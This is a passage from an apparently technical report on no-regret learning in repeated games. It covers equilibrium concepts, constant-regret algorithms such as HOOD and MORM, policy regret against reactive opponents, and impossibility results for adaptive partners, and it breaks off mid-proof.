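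Suppose m players repeat the same game and see one another's actions after each round. From player i's point of view, the outcome y is the list of the other players' actions. Let z_T be the empirical distribution of joint play, which gives the share of the first T rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. Player i's average regret is then

max over k of [ sum over all (a, y) of z_T(a, y) × ( u_i(k, y) − u_i(a, y) ) ].

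The same formula applies to any joint distribution z. If its value is at most zero for every player, z is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator could draw a combination of actions from z and privately recommend to each player their part of it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player expects to gain by committing in advance to one action instead of following these recommendations. The set of coarse correlated equilibria is also called the Hannan set.

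If every player is Hannan-consistent, then with probability one every limit point of z_T lies in the Hannan set, because the formula is continuous in z and the joint distributions form a closed and bounded set. The distance from z_T to the Hannan set therefore tends to zero. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes this result as well known. The players need not use the same policy or know one another's payoffs.

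The result also has a version for finitely many rounds. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, notes that the most any player could gain per round by switching to a constant action equals the largest average regret among the players. If no player's total regret exceeds 59 points after 10,000 rounds, joint play is within 0.006 of satisfying the definition.

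### Average play in zero-sum games

The result is much stronger when two players have opposite interests. Let the row player receive u(a, b) and the column player 1 − u(a, b), which is a zero-sum game with payoffs shifted to lie between 0 and 1. Let x̄ and ȳ be the frequencies with which the two players have used their actions, and ū the row player's average payoff. If their average regrets are at most ε₁ and ε₂, then

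max over a of u(a, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε₁ and min over b of u(x̄, b) ≥ ū − ε₂.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

max over a of u(a, ȳ) − min over b of u(x̄, b) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

Farina (2023), in *Learning in games*, calls the left-hand side the saddle point gap. The gap is zero exactly when neither player can gain by deviating from x̄ or ȳ, so the average mixed actions become optimal as the regrets vanish.

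This also proves the minimax theorem. Let V₁ be the row player's minmax value, where the column player commits to a distribution first, and let V₂ be the highest payoff the row player can guarantee by committing first. V₁ is at least V₂, because replying to a known distribution is never a disadvantage. V₁ is also at most the first term of the gap, and V₂ is at least the second, so V₁ − V₂ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂. Since both regrets can be made arbitrarily small, V₁ and V₂ must be equal. The argument is not circular if the players use exponential weights, because that policy's bound can be proved without the minimax theorem. The two inequalities also imply that ū lies between V₁ − ε₁ and V₁ + ε₂, so average payoffs approach the value of the game.

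For example, suppose both players have two actions, use exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, and respond to each other's probabilities instead of the actions drawn. Each player's regret is at most 59 points, so the saddle point gap of their average mixed actions is at most 0.012.

### How little the Hannan set can rule out

In other games, the set can contain very strange behaviour. Suppose two players each go left or right and want to match. Each may also pay a fee of 0.1, which achieves nothing. Payoffs are the same for both players:

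| Player's own action | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.1 |
| Left, paying the fee | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | 0.1 | 1 |
| Right, paying the fee | 0 | 0.9 |

Paying the fee is strictly dominated, since going the same way without paying always earns 0.1 more. Suppose the players alternate: both go left and pay, then both go right and pay. Each averages 0.9. Always going left or always going right, without paying, would have averaged only 0.55. Neither player has external regret, so this pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though it puts all its weight on strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, point out that the Hannan set can contain such distributions, so convergence to it often reveals very little about what players will do.

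Some Hannan-consistent policies do produce this pattern. For example, each player could follow the script until the other departs from it, then switch permanently to exponential weights. The standard policies are more sensible. Under exponential weights with the decreasing learning rate from earlier, after 10,000 rounds the probability of going left and paying is less than a ten-billionth of the probability of going left without paying.

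### Internal regret and correlated equilibrium

A player in this example would do better by dropping the fee while still alternating. External regret misses this improvement, but internal regret captures it. For each pair of actions a and b, define

R_T(a → b) = sum of [ u(b, y_t) − u(a, y_t) ] over the rounds in which the player used a.

Internal regret is the largest of these numbers. Swap regret is the gain from switching every action to its own best replacement at the same time, so it is at least as large as internal and external regret, and at most N times internal regret. In the example, average external regret is −0.35. Replacing "left, paying the fee" with "left" gains 0.1 in half the rounds, so average internal regret is 0.05. Average swap regret is 0.10, because the player can also drop the fee on the right.

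The corresponding equilibrium lets players react to the mediator. A joint distribution z is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every pair of actions a and b,

sum over y of z(a, y) × ( u(b, y) − u(a, y) ) ≤ 0.

A player who hears the recommendation a then has no reason to play b instead. When z is the empirical distribution z_T, the left-hand side equals R_T(a → b)/T. The earlier limit argument therefore shows that if every player's average internal regret vanishes, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Farina proves the finite version, in which the largest average internal regret bounds the gain from any replacement. A correlated equilibrium never puts weight on a strictly dominated action, since the player would always gain by replacing that action.

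*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to distinguish these concepts. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomize independently and nobody can gain by changing their own probabilities. In this game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, and the ties bring each player's average score down to −2 per round.

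A mediator who picks evenly among the six combinations without a tie raises the average to 0. This is a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other was told to play paper or scissors, and switching to either would risk a tie. If the mediator picks evenly between only scissors against paper and paper against scissors, the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because even the best constant action, rock, would also average 0. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other was told to play scissors and could win by switching to rock.

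Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a simple way to turn any policy with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The agent runs N copies of the policy, one for each action. If copy a recommends the distribution q_a, the agent plays a distribution p satisfying p = sum over a of p(a) q_a, as in conditional smooth fictitious play. It then reports to copy a the payoffs of all actions multiplied by p(a). Suppose each copy has an external regret of at most r points. Then, under the payoffs reported to copy a, always playing any fixed action b would have earned at most r more than following the copy's recommendations. Now choose a replacement b for each a and add these inequalities over all copies. The replacements' total is what the agent would have expected to earn by swapping each a for its b, and the recommendations' total is the agent's actual expected payoff, because of the equation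 for p. Swap regret is therefore at most Nr. With exponential weights, a more careful version of the argument bounds average swap regret by 2√(N ln N / T), or about 0.024 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

### Why play need not reach a Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibria are exactly the coarse correlated equilibria in which players act independently. Players with separate policies randomize independently within each round, but an average of independent distributions need not be independent, as Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) point out in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*. In the game with the fee, for example, each player goes left half the time, yet they always go the same way.

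One obstacle is that the players don't know one another's payoffs. A learning rule is uncoupled if it doesn't use the other players' payoff functions, and the policies in this report are all uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule in a broad class of smooth, continuous-time rules leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. An equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs, but each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs.

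Another obstacle is that Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players, which means it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. If a simple learning rule always reached an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find one quickly by simulating the players. This argument does not rule out slow convergence, and it does not apply to coarse correlated equilibria. Ha notes that linear programming finds one of these in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

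In some games the standard policies do better than the general theory guarantees. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study two-player games in which both players use policies such as regret matching, which play only actions with positive regret whenever there are any. If the largest average regret is ε, every such action earns within ε of a best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. Average play therefore comes to resemble continuous-time fictitious play, with vanishing errors. Average play approaches the set of Nash equilibria in potential games, for example, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change actions, but it may never converge in Shapley's game.

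Even when average play converges to a Nash equilibrium, the probabilities that players use from day to day may not. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, consider games with two players and two actions each, in which the only equilibrium requires both to randomize. Matching pennies is one. They make three assumptions about each player's policy:

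- Its expected regret grows no faster than √T against any opponent.
- It depends only on the round number and the frequencies of the opponent's past actions.
- In each round, its probability of a given action only rises or only falls as the frequency of one of the opponent's actions increases.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the players' mixed actions cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

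Low regret causes the instability. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin for t rounds and then shows heads for α√t rounds. During the coin tosses, every policy has the same expected payoff as announcing heads each time. During the run of heads, a policy that keeps its probabilities near 1/2 falls about α√t/2 points behind this constant choice. If α is large enough, this exceeds the policy's regret bound, so the policy must move well away from 1/2 at some point in the run. But the policy responds only to frequencies, and even if the opponent never stops tossing the coin, chance keeps producing shifts of similar size.

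Exponential weights with the decreasing learning rate shows the effect. After 10,000 coin tosses, the lead of heads over tails has a standard deviation of 100. If heads leads by that much, the policy announces heads with a probability of about 84 per cent. After a million tosses, the standard deviation is 1,000 and the learning rate is a tenth as large, so a lead of one standard deviation again gives 84 per cent. The probability that one side leads by at least one standard deviation is about a third, however late the round.

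The result changes if players can see each other's exact probabilities. Exponential weights then drifts away from an equilibrium in which both players randomize, but optimistic versions, which give extra weight to the latest payoffs, can converge to it. Muthukumar and colleagues show that optimistic versions lose this advantage when players see only the actions drawn. They also conjecture that the third assumption is unnecessary.

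### Faster learning in self-play

Although day-to-day play may never settle, players who all use a suitable rule can have much less regret than √T. The simplest such rule is Optimistic Hedge, which is exponential weights with the most recent payoffs counted twice, the second time as a prediction of the next round's payoffs. The results below assume that each player sees the expected payoff of every action against the others' current mixed actions.

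In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis and three co-authors found an inequality that explains the improvement. Apart from constant factors, a player's regret under an optimistic rule is at most

(ln N)/η + η × (sum of squared changes in payoffs) − (1/η) × (sum of squared changes in the player's own probabilities).

A player's expected payoffs change only when other players change their probabilities. With learning rate η, those probabilities change by at most order η per round, so the squared changes in payoffs sum to at most order η²T over T rounds. For a fixed game size, regret is therefore at most of order 1/η + η³T, which is of order T^(1/4) when η = T^(−1/4).

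Adding the inequality over all players gives a better result for the group: the sum of their regrets stays bounded however long they play. This is because each player's movement causes the changes in the others' payoffs, so the negative terms can cancel the positive ones. But regret can be negative, so one player may still have large regret if another has large negative regret, as Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) explain in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*.

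Researchers took 11 years to obtain a constant bound for each player. The table gives selected bounds for m players with N actions each, leaving out constant factors.

| Date | Policy | Bound on each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic methods, including Optimistic Hedge | √m ln N × T^(1/4) |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge, with a new analysis | m ln N × (ln T)⁴ |
| 2022 | Optimistic method with a logarithmic bonus | mN ln T |
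| 2025 | Optimistic Hedge with a varying learning rate | m (ln N)² ln T |
| August 2026 | ECHO-OFTRL | m²¹ (ln N)⁴ |
| September 2026 | HOOD | m³ (ln N)² |
| September 2026 | MORM | √m ln N |

In their 2021 analysis, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich examined changes in the payoffs, changes in those changes, and so on. When everyone learns slowly, these higher-order differences become very small, so payoffs are more predictable than the first differences suggest. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) reduced the bound for the same policy to √m ln N ln T.

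### HOOD and constant regret

HOOD stands for "higher-order optimism with discounting". Omar Abbadi, Rida Laraki and Panayotis Mertikopoulos introduced it in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*. Let g_t(a) be the expected payoff of action a in round t minus the player's own expected payoff. Before each round, the player predicts g_t from the last m + 1 rounds:

ĝ_t = sum over k from 1 to m + 1 of (−1)^(k+1) C(m+1, k) [ (1 − δ^k) g_{t−k} + δ^k ĝ_{t−k} ],

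where C(m+1, k) is a binomial coefficient and δ = m/(m + 1). With δ = 0, the formula would continue the recent values of g along a polynomial curve, but an error could then grow by a factor of up to 2^(m+1). Discounting avoids this exponential factor.

The player adds the prediction to the running total of g for each action and applies exponential weights. The policy also lowers its learning rate when the player has done much better than every constant action. The method behind this adjustment lets the proof bound the positive part of each player's regret separately, so one player's negative regret can't offset another's positive regret.

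The number m + 1 comes from the game having m players. A payoff changes only when some player's probabilities change, and those changes depend on that player's payoffs. Each further difference traces the change back one more step. The proof already controls any term in which a player appears for the second time, so an uncontrolled term must involve a new player at every step, which is impossible after m steps.

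For payoffs between −1 and 1, each player's regret never exceeds

45(m + 1)³ [16 + 4 ln N + (ln N)²].

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bound halves, to about 11,700 points for two players with two actions each. The ordinary bound for exponential weights exceeds this only after about 395 million rounds.

Liu and colleagues reached constant regret independently and slightly earlier. Their policy, ECHO-OFTRL, also predicts payoffs from higher-order differences and adjusts its speed, but it builds the prediction from a chain of moving averages. Its bound contains the factor (m + 1)²¹, which is already about 10 billion for two players. They did not try to reduce the exponent.

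Constant regret is compatible with the √T lower bound because that bound relies on unpredictable payoffs, such as fair coin flips. In self-play, every player's payoffs come from one fixed game and from rules that change action probabilities gradually. Constant regret also requires the players to observe exact expected payoffs. If they saw only the payoffs from the actions drawn, random noise would generally make it impossible.

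HOOD's constant regret bound holds only if every player uses HOOD. To guard against opponents who don't, a player can follow HOOD until their regret exceeds the bound, then switch permanently to a policy with a √T regret guarantee. If everyone uses HOOD, the switch never happens.

### Simpler rules for constant regret

Soleymani and Piliouras obtained a much smaller bound with the policy MORM, which predicts only from the previous round. MORM is a form of regret matching that multiplies each action's weight by a factor based on the action's latest payoff. Its regret is at most 96√m (2 + ln N), or about 366 points for two players with two actions. In such a game, this bound guarantees average regret of at most 0.0001 after about 3.7 million rounds, compared with about 35 million for exponential weights. More generally, they note that players with constant regret reach a coarse correlated equilibrium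 to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Plain Optimistic Hedge can also have constant regret. Ha proved this for a sufficiently small fixed learning rate, but the proof does not give the size of the constant. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that the size depends on the number of players. With two players, a suitable learning rate gives a regret bound of order N ln N. With three or more, some games force regret exponential in the size of the game, and unless the learning rate is exponentially small, regret in some games grows in proportion to T.

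In the three-player example, two players fall into a four-round cycle while the third observes them. The third player's payoffs then change so quickly that the previous round is a misleading guide to the next. With only two players, a player's payoffs change only when the opponent moves, and the opponent moves only in response to that player, which limits such oscillations.

*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) removes the exponential constant by letting the learning rate vary. Its policy learns more slowly when its regret, measured against a smoothed version of the best constant action, moves far from zero in either direction. If the policy used ordinary regret for this adjustment, its regret could grow in proportion to T. With the smoothed version, regret matches MORM's order of √m ln N when everyone uses the policy, and stays of order √(T ln N)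 against any other opponents.

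## What goes wrong when the opponent reacts?

External regret holds the opponent's actions fixed, so it can be misleading when the opponent responds to the agent, and the error can be large in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent's payoffs below come from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026).

| Agent's action | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
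|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous action. An agent that always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later round, or 20.8 points over 100 rounds. Against the same opponent actions, one cooperation followed by 99 defections, always cooperating would have earned only 0.6 points, so the agent has no external regret. But if the agent had cooperated every time, it would have earned 60 points, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated too.

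Suppose the agent also plays tit-for-tat. Both players cooperate in every round, and the agent earns 60 points. Always defecting against those 100 cooperations would have earned 100, so the agent's external regret is 40. This regret keeps growing by 0.4 per round, so tit-for-tat is not Hannan-consistent. Yet the agent could have earned at most 60.4 against this opponent, by defecting only in the last round. Any earlier defection gains at most 0.4 in the current round and loses at least 0.6 in the next, when the opponent retaliates.

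Every Hannan-consistent policy does badly against tit-for-tat. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating, so each cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the agent's regret for not always defecting. A Hannan-consistent policy must therefore cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's moves, so both players defect in almost every round and the agent's average payoff falls to 0.2. For exponential weights over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound of 59 points limits the agent to about 295 cooperations on average, which keeps its expected payoff below 0.23 per round.

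The same argument shows that two Hannan-consistent players end up defecting against each other almost all the time. Two players using tit-for-tat would each earn 0.6 per round, and Liu and colleagues note that this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

Hannan's guarantee still holds against reactive opponents, since external regret still vanishes. But external regret no longer measures what the alternative would have earned. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe the comparison as one in which the opponent reacts to the agent's real actions while the agent "somehow manages to secretly play" different ones.

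They also point out that an agent can keep external regret low by making the alternatives look worse. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain action, the opponent makes every action pay 0 in the next round. An agent that keeps repeating this action earns nothing after the first round. With the opponent's responses held fixed, no other action would have earned anything in those rounds either, so the agent's external regret never exceeds one point.

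### Policy regret

Policy regret instead asks what the alternative would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the agent's payoff in round t if its actions so far are a_1, …, a_t. The function depends on the whole sequence because the opponent may have reacted to any of these actions. When the alternatives are constant actions,

policy regret = max over a of [ u_1(a) + u_2(a, a) + … + u_T(a, …, a) ] − E[ u_1(a_1) + u_2(a_1, a_2) + … + u_T(a_1, …, a_T) ].

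In the first bracket, the agent has played a from the start. External regret would use u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) there, which changes only the action in round t. The two definitions agree if the opponent is oblivious, because earlier actions then have no effect on the payoff. Arora and colleagues introduced the term but credited Neri Merhav and co-authors with addressing the problem in 2002.

For 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the agents in opposite ways:

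| Agent | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 60 | 40 | 0 |

No policy can make both average external regret and average policy regret go to zero against this opponent. In any round but the last, cooperating instead of defecting raises the agent's total payoff by at least 0.2. Average policy regret can therefore go to zero only if the share of rounds in which the agent defects also goes to zero, and average external regret then approaches 0.4. If average external regret goes to zero instead, the agent defects in almost every round and its average policy regret approaches 0.4.

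Liu and colleagues define a stricter measure, repeated policy regret, which compares the player with alternatives that can respond to the history of play, not just constant actions. By this measure, tit-for-tat against itself has a regret of only 0.4 points, however many rounds are played, because the only improvement is to defect in the last round.

However, this measure is too demanding if the alternatives are unrestricted, even against an oblivious opponent. For any fixed sequence of outcomes, some strategy that counts the rounds can match every outcome, as can the benchmark with one category per round. The results below use constant actions as the alternatives.

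### Why no policy can always avoid policy regret

Arora and colleagues give a short proof that no policy has vanishing average policy regret against every reactive opponent. Let y be the agent's most likely first action, with probability p ≥ 1/N. Every action has reward 1 in the first round. If the agent starts with y, the opponent sets all rewards to 0 in every later round. Otherwise, all rewards stay at 1.

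From the second round on, the agent loses an expected p points per round, while always playing any one action other than y would have lost nothing. Average policy regret therefore approaches at least p, which is 1/2 or more when there are two actions. External regret is zero, because all actions give the same loss in any given round.

This opponent sets a trap, as in HeavenHell, but policy regret can also be large when no mistake is permanent. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent designed to exploit Exp3, the version of exponential weights for agents that see only their own payoffs. The opponent runs the same calculation as Exp3 and sets each action's loss equal to that action's current probability. Whenever an action becomes more probable, its loss rises, so the probabilities move back towards equality. With two actions, Exp3 loses about 1/2 point per round, or about 5,000 points over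 10,000 rounds.

With the usual learning rate for 10,000 rounds, an agent that repeated one action would lose only about 83 points in total. The loss version of Exp3 estimates a loss by dividing it by the action's probability. Since the opponent sets the loss equal to that probability, each repetition adds 1 to the action's estimated loss. The probability that the opponent calculates for the action, and so the real loss, soon falls towards zero.

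These opponents can attach any payoff to any history. Liu and colleagues show that policy regret can also be unavoidable in an ordinary game with a fixed payoff table, even if the opponent reacts only once. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra actions, M₁ and M₂. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent earns 0.75 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The opponent plays as follows:

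- In round 1, it plays M₁ or M₂.
- In round 2, it copies the agent's first action if it played M₁, and does the opposite if it played M₂.
- From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous action forever.

The opponent knows the agent's policy, so it can choose whichever of M₁ and M₂ makes it defect forever with probability at least 1/2. Even if the agent then always defects, it averages at most 0.625. The opponent would have cooperated forever if the agent had always cooperated after M₁, which averages 0.75, or always defected after M₂, which averages 1. Average policy regret is therefore at least 0.125 in the long run, even though the opponent has to remember only the previous round.

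### Slightly responsive opponents

Hannan's theorem implies that vanishing external regret is possible even against responsive players. An often-cited result is easy to misread as contradicting this. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, state that no-regret play is impossible if at least one player is "slightly responsive". Liu and colleagues cite this in their introduction as showing that vanishing external regret is impossible against responsive players.

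The abstract of an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Regret Minimization in Repeated Games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2010), makes the intended meaning clearer. It criticizes ordinary regret minimization for ignoring how an agent's actions affect opponents' later behaviour, which can lead to unrealistic play. It reports that agents cannot always achieve no regret under an "amended notion of regret" that corrects this defect. The impossibility therefore concerns a measure like policy regret.

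### A partner who never forgives

In a cooperative task, a partner has no reason to set traps, so one might hope that policy regret would be easier to control. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, study an agent, Alice, who knows the payoffs of a repeated game but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. Let V(π, φ) be the lower limit of Alice's expected average payoff when she follows policy π and Bob follows strategy φ. Her regret is

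max over constant actions a of V(a, φ) − V(π, φ).

Loftin and Oliehoek call this adaptive regret. It is policy regret measured as a long-run average.

Their first example uses these payoffs for Alice, which go up to 2 instead of 1:

| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ | Bob plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays a₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two grim-trigger strategies, in which he punishes a single deviation forever. Under the first, he plays b₁ until Alice plays a₂, then b₃ forever. Under the second, he plays b₂ until Alice plays a₁, then b₃ forever. Alice could average 2 against either strategy if she knew which one he was using.

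She has to choose her first action without knowing this. Suppose she starts with a₁ with probability q. A wrong start limits her to 1 per round, so she can average at most 1 + q against the first strategy and 2 − q against the second. The smaller of these is largest at q = 1/2, where both are 3/2. Alice can therefore guarantee an average of at most 3/2 out of a possible 2, which she gets by tossing a coin to choose her first action and then repeating it.

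Loftin and Oliehoek think an agent could reasonably switch to a safe action, such as b₃ here, if its partner did not behave as expected at first. Grim-trigger strategies may therefore be realistic even for a partner who wants to cooperate.

### A partner who forgives every mistake

Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out permanent punishment. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if each of Alice's actions a has a value μ_a such that, if she starts repeating a after any history, her expected average payoff from then on approaches μ_a.

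Fictitious play is an open-ended strategy when both players receive the same payoffs. Suppose Bob uses it in the game above and Alice plays a₁ for 1,000 rounds. If she then switches to a₂, Bob keeps playing b₁ until she has played a₂ more often than a₁. She earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds and then 2 per round for as long as she continues. In a trial of 500 rounds, a₂ would wrongly appear worthless.

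After 10,000 rounds of a₁, she would have to persist for about 10,000 rounds to see any benefit, so no fixed trial length is long enough in every situation. As in the building without a lift, recovery is always possible but can be slow.

One might still expect some policy to succeed with every open-ended partner, since Alice has unlimited time and no mistake is permanent. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that none does. For every N ≥ 3, there is a game with N actions for each player such that, for any learning algorithm Alice uses and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, some open-ended partner gives her a regret of at least

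½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]².

In each round, Alice earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If Bob chooses uniformly at random from the N actions, she averages 1/N whatever she does.

The proof uses two versions of Bob, both of whom start by choosing at random. One will later reward a particular action that Alice has to find. The other will reward any action, but only if Alice repeats it for long enough. While Bob's choices are random, Alice can't tell which version she faces, so she doesn't know whether to keep searching or repeat one action.

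### Learners that eventually commit

Suppose first that Alice is certain to settle on some action eventually and repeat it forever. Bob knows her algorithm but not her random draws, so he can find a round τ by which she will have settled with probability at least 1 − δ if he plays at random. He also finds the action e that she is least likely to have settled on by then. The probabilities for the N actions add up to at most one, so the probability for e is at most 1/N.

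Bob plays at random for the first τ rounds. After that, he plays e whenever Alice played e in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. This strategy is open-ended because, whatever happened before, Alice gets 1 per round in the long run if she commits to e and 1/N if she commits to any other action.

If Alice has settled on another action by round τ, she never plays e again. Bob's choices stay random, so she sees no sign that a better action exists, and she averages 1/N. She can do better only if she has settled on e, which has probability at most 1/N, or has not yet settled, which has probability at most δ. Even if she earns 1 per round in both of those cases, her expected average is at most 2/N + δ. Always playing e would have averaged 1, so

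regret ≥ (N − 2)/N − δ.

With ten actions, Alice can expect to average little more than 0.2. The proof holds however long she explores before she settles, because Bob can choose a later τ.

### Learners that explore forever

Suppose instead that Alice never stops changing her action. Each change starts a new run, in which she repeats one action. At the start of each run, Bob uses her algorithm to calculate a waiting time long enough that she will almost certainly change again before it ends. He limits the probability that she doesn't to δ/2 in the first run, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third, and so on. He plays at random during the waiting time. If Alice hasn't changed her action when it ends, he matches that action until she does.

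This version of Bob is open-ended too, and every constant action is worth 1 per round in the long run. Alice only has to keep her current action for longer than Bob predicts. But the probability that she does so in any run is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. Otherwise, she sees only random play and averages 1/N. Therefore

regret ≥ (N − 1)/N − δ.

Longer trials do not help. If Alice plans to try successive actions for 100, 200 and 400 rounds, Bob waits the full length of each trial before he would start to match her. Loftin and Oliehoek note that several earlier algorithms, which test strategies over longer and longer periods, can fail in this way. The guarantees for those algorithms assume a limit on how long a fair trial needs to be.

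Exponential weights with the usual decreasing learning rate also fails here, because its choices never settle when Bob plays at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, Bob plays at random in every round, so every constant action averages 1/N against his actual choices and external regret vanishes. Yet if Alice had repeated any one action from the start, Bob would have matched it in every round from some point on.

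### Mixtures of the two

Alice's algorithm might also leave to chance whether she ever commits to an action. Let γ be the probability that she never commits when Bob plays at random.

Alice's regret against the version of Bob who rewards a particular action is now at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, because γ is added to the probability that she has not settled by round τ. Her regret against the version who rewards persistence is at least γ[(N − 1)/N − δ]. This bound has a factor of γ because this Bob eventually matches Alice if she settles.

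Bob can work out γ from Alice's algorithm and use whichever strategy gives the larger bound. Write x = (N − 2)/N − δ. Replacing N − 1 by N − 2 in the second bound only lowers it, so Alice's regret is at least the larger of

x − γ and γx.

As γ increases, the first expression decreases and the second increases. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, at γ = x/(1 + x), where both are x²/(1 + x). Since x is less than 1, this is at least x²/2, which is the bound in the theorem.

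As δ approaches 0, the lower bounds on Alice's regret are:

| Number of actions | Alice eventually commits | Alice explores forever | Any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The general bound approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows. The last step of the proof makes it slightly weaker than necessary. With ten actions, x²/(1 + x) is about 0.36, which Alice faces if she explores forever with probability 44 per cent. With two actions, the general bound would be zero, so the theorem requires at least three.

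### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows only that no single algorithm succeeds with all open-ended partners. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's algorithm, and a different algorithm may do well against it. For example, if Alice kept returning to every action from time to time, she would soon discover the one that the first version of Bob rewards. If she repeated her first action forever, she would eventually earn 1 per round from the second version.

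Loftin and Oliehoek also let Bob choose any strategy without considering his payoffs, so his motives need not be sensible. If he shares Alice's payoffs, as partners in a common task would, he loses as much as she does by playing at random. They suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only when there is a reason to. For example, if Bob is certain that Alice will always play a₁ in the grim-trigger game, he has no use for a threat, because always playing b₁ is simpler and earns the same. They leave finding algorithms with guarantees under such assumptions to future work.

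The same lower bound applies to open-ended regret, a more lenient measure that Loftin and Oliehoek also define. It compares Alice's average with what a constant action could still achieve after the worst possible finite history. This removes the penalty for falling into a trap, so the grim-trigger example no longer counts against her. But an open-ended partner gives each constant action the same long-run value after every history, including the worst, so the two measures are equal for such partners.

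The theorem also covers Bayesian learners. A Bayesian Alice could in principle learn to play well if her prior gave positive probability to Bob's actual strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek explain that such a prior is hard to construct when Bob is also a Bayesian learner, because his strategy depends on his beliefs about Alice's strategy, which in turn depends on the prior she is trying to choose.

The most important technical limit is what Bob can compute. The strategy of rewarding a particular action needs only two fixed numbers, τ and e, so a simple program can carry it out. If Alice is certain to keep exploring, a program can also carry out Bob's other strategy by simulating her algorithm further and further ahead until she is almost certain to have changed her action.

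This simulation may never finish if Alice's algorithm leaves to chance whether she ever commits. After some histories, the probability that she will change again may never get close enough to one, however far ahead Bob looks. The general theorem therefore allows Bob to use strategies that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learning algorithm can guarantee zero regret with every computable open-ended partner.

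## Which limits on the opponent restore a guarantee?

No policy has vanishing policy regret against every reactive opponent, but some policies achieve it if the opponent has a short memory, settles into a stable pattern during a trial, or changes its behaviour only gradually. Another approach limits the opponent to strategies that the agent already considers possible.

### Opponents with a short memory

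An opponent has memory m if the agent's payoff in each round depends only on the round number, the agent's current action and its previous m actions. An oblivious opponent has memory 0, and tit-for-tat has memory 1, as does an environment that charges a fee whenever the agent changes its action.

Arora and colleagues found a simple way to turn low external regret into low policy regret against such opponents. The agent divides the T rounds into blocks of τ > m rounds. At the start of each block, an ordinary policy such as Exp3 chooses an action, and the agent repeats it until the block ends. The policy then receives the block's average payoff as its payoff for a single round.

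In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, cooperating for a block of 100 rounds gives an average payoff of at least 0.594 per round, even if the opponent defects in the first round to punish an earlier defection. Defecting for the whole block gives at most 0.208 per round. The policy therefore learns to cooperate, although defection gives a higher payoff in any single round.

To prove the general bound, let J = T/τ be the number of blocks, and suppose the ordinary policy has expected external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, even against reactive opponents. Take any constant action a and consider three expected totals:

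- A is what the agent actually earns.
- B adds up what each block would have earned if the agent had played a in that block only, after its real history.
- C is what the agent would have earned by playing a from the first round.

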